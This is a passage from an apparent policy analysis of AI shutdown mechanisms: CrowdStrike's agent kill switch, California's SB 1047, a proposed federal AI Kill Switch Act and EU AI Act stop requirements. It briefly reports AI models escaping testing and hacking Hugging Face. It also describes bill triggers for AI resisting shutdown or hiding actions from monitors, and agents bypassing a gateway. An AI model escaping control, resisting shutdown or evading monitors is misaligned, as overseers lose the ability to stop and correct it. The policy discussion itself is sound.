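CrowdStrike advertised more than it had released. In a press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the company promised to "terminate the agent at its root, where it runs". According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), only the gateway control was available at launch, and CrowdStrike gave no date for stopping agents on the computers where they run. CrowdStrike's own summary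 (2026) is more careful, describing control over model access now and a foundation for containing agents later. Cutting off an agent's access to a model does not stop a script the agent has already started, and an agent that can reach a model by another path may bypass the gateway.

Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik called such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" because it can't recall messages or undo payments. The same limit applies to every method of stopping an AI in this report, including a shutdown by the developer.

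The launch is decent evidence that customers want to be able to stop AI themselves. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said customers had told Anthropic that they needed CrowdStrike before they could deploy its AI, according to *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (杨, 2026). But he was promoting his product, and there are no sales figures for the switch alone because the gateway comes with a larger package at no separate charge. Buying this protection also gives a business another supplier that could stop its work, because CrowdStrike needs deep access to customers' computers and crashed millions of them in 2024 with one faulty file.

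### Laws that would require a switch

If the market doesn't reward developers for keeping the ability to shut down their models, governments can require it. California nearly did in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) reports claims from Silicon Valley that the bill would drive start-ups out of the state and prevent companies such as Meta from operating open models.

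The objection about open models was strong against the early text, since Meta can't shut down a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. Amendments then limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled. Open-weight developers kept objecting, largely because they could be liable for what others did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

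The amendment was fair to Meta, but it also left the models that are hardest to stop outside the shutdown rule.

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill with the same gap. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company that only publishes weights would not be covered, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and consider how developers release their weights. Lieu argued in August that closed models were the urgent problem because they were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep.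 Ted Lieu, 2026).

Covered developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts. The department could order them to use these powers after a "covered incident", which includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
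- the AI hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. But the bill's text covers any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend, whether or not it is risky. A customer-service agent that starts offering unauthorised discounts might qualify. Buyers have been most suspicious of switches with open-ended triggers like this one.

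The bill might also not cover the events that prompted it. It excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped, though they hacked Hugging Face outside the controlled environment. Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 episode, in which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law", but a weakness in a model's safeguards isn't a covered incident until something happens.

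A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request wouldn't suspend the order, and could also go to court.

Customers would get less protection. The developer would have to tell them about an order as far as practicable, but only after receiving it, and they could not appeal it themselves. The department would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which could matter more to a hospital than an appeal. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern about business continuity, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill as a risk for corporate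 technology chiefs to plan for.

Supporters expect customers to welcome the bill. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". He may be right about customers who fear a malfunction, although many of them would rather control the switch themselves. Lieu's office also cites a poll from the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown ability. The poll measured public opinion, but companies choose most of the AI the bill would cover.

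A law can instead require a stop that the buyer controls. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems classed as high-risk, such as those that manage power supplies, must be designed so that the people overseeing them can halt them with a stop button or something similar. The Danish grid company would have no reason to object to such a stop.

### When foreign buyers can go elsewhere

If a rule required every American developer to include a shutdown switch, none could win customers from another by dropping it. Foreign buyers could still choose a Chinese or French model. The bill, still a proposal in November, would probably drive few of them away, because the US government showed in June that it could already order a shutdown under existing law.

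A better law might reduce the penalty. If Washington could order a shutdown only after a narrowly defined incident, and customers had a fallback, foreign buyers could use a lower risk figure in the expected-loss rule. The Lieu–Moran bill doesn't offer this, because it leaves the export powers in place. Another draft under negotiation in the Senate would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before its release would at least keep customers from losing something they already use.

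Foreign buyers also have fewer alternatives if their own governments want the same power. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and this applies to France's Mistral as well as to Anthropic. A German company that moved from Claude to a model hosted by Mistral would still use a model that regulators could order off the market, but the order would come from the EU. Many Europeans would prefer that, which suggests that they object more to the US government having this power than to the power itself. If several governments had similar rules and told each other about dangerous models, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, a developer would lose little business by making its models easy to shut down.

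This would work much less well for open weights, because regulators can't recall the copies. It wouldn't help much if Washington extended its rule to open-weight developers, because they could comply only by keeping their models closed. Foreign buyers who wanted their own copies would then have even more reason to download Chinese models.
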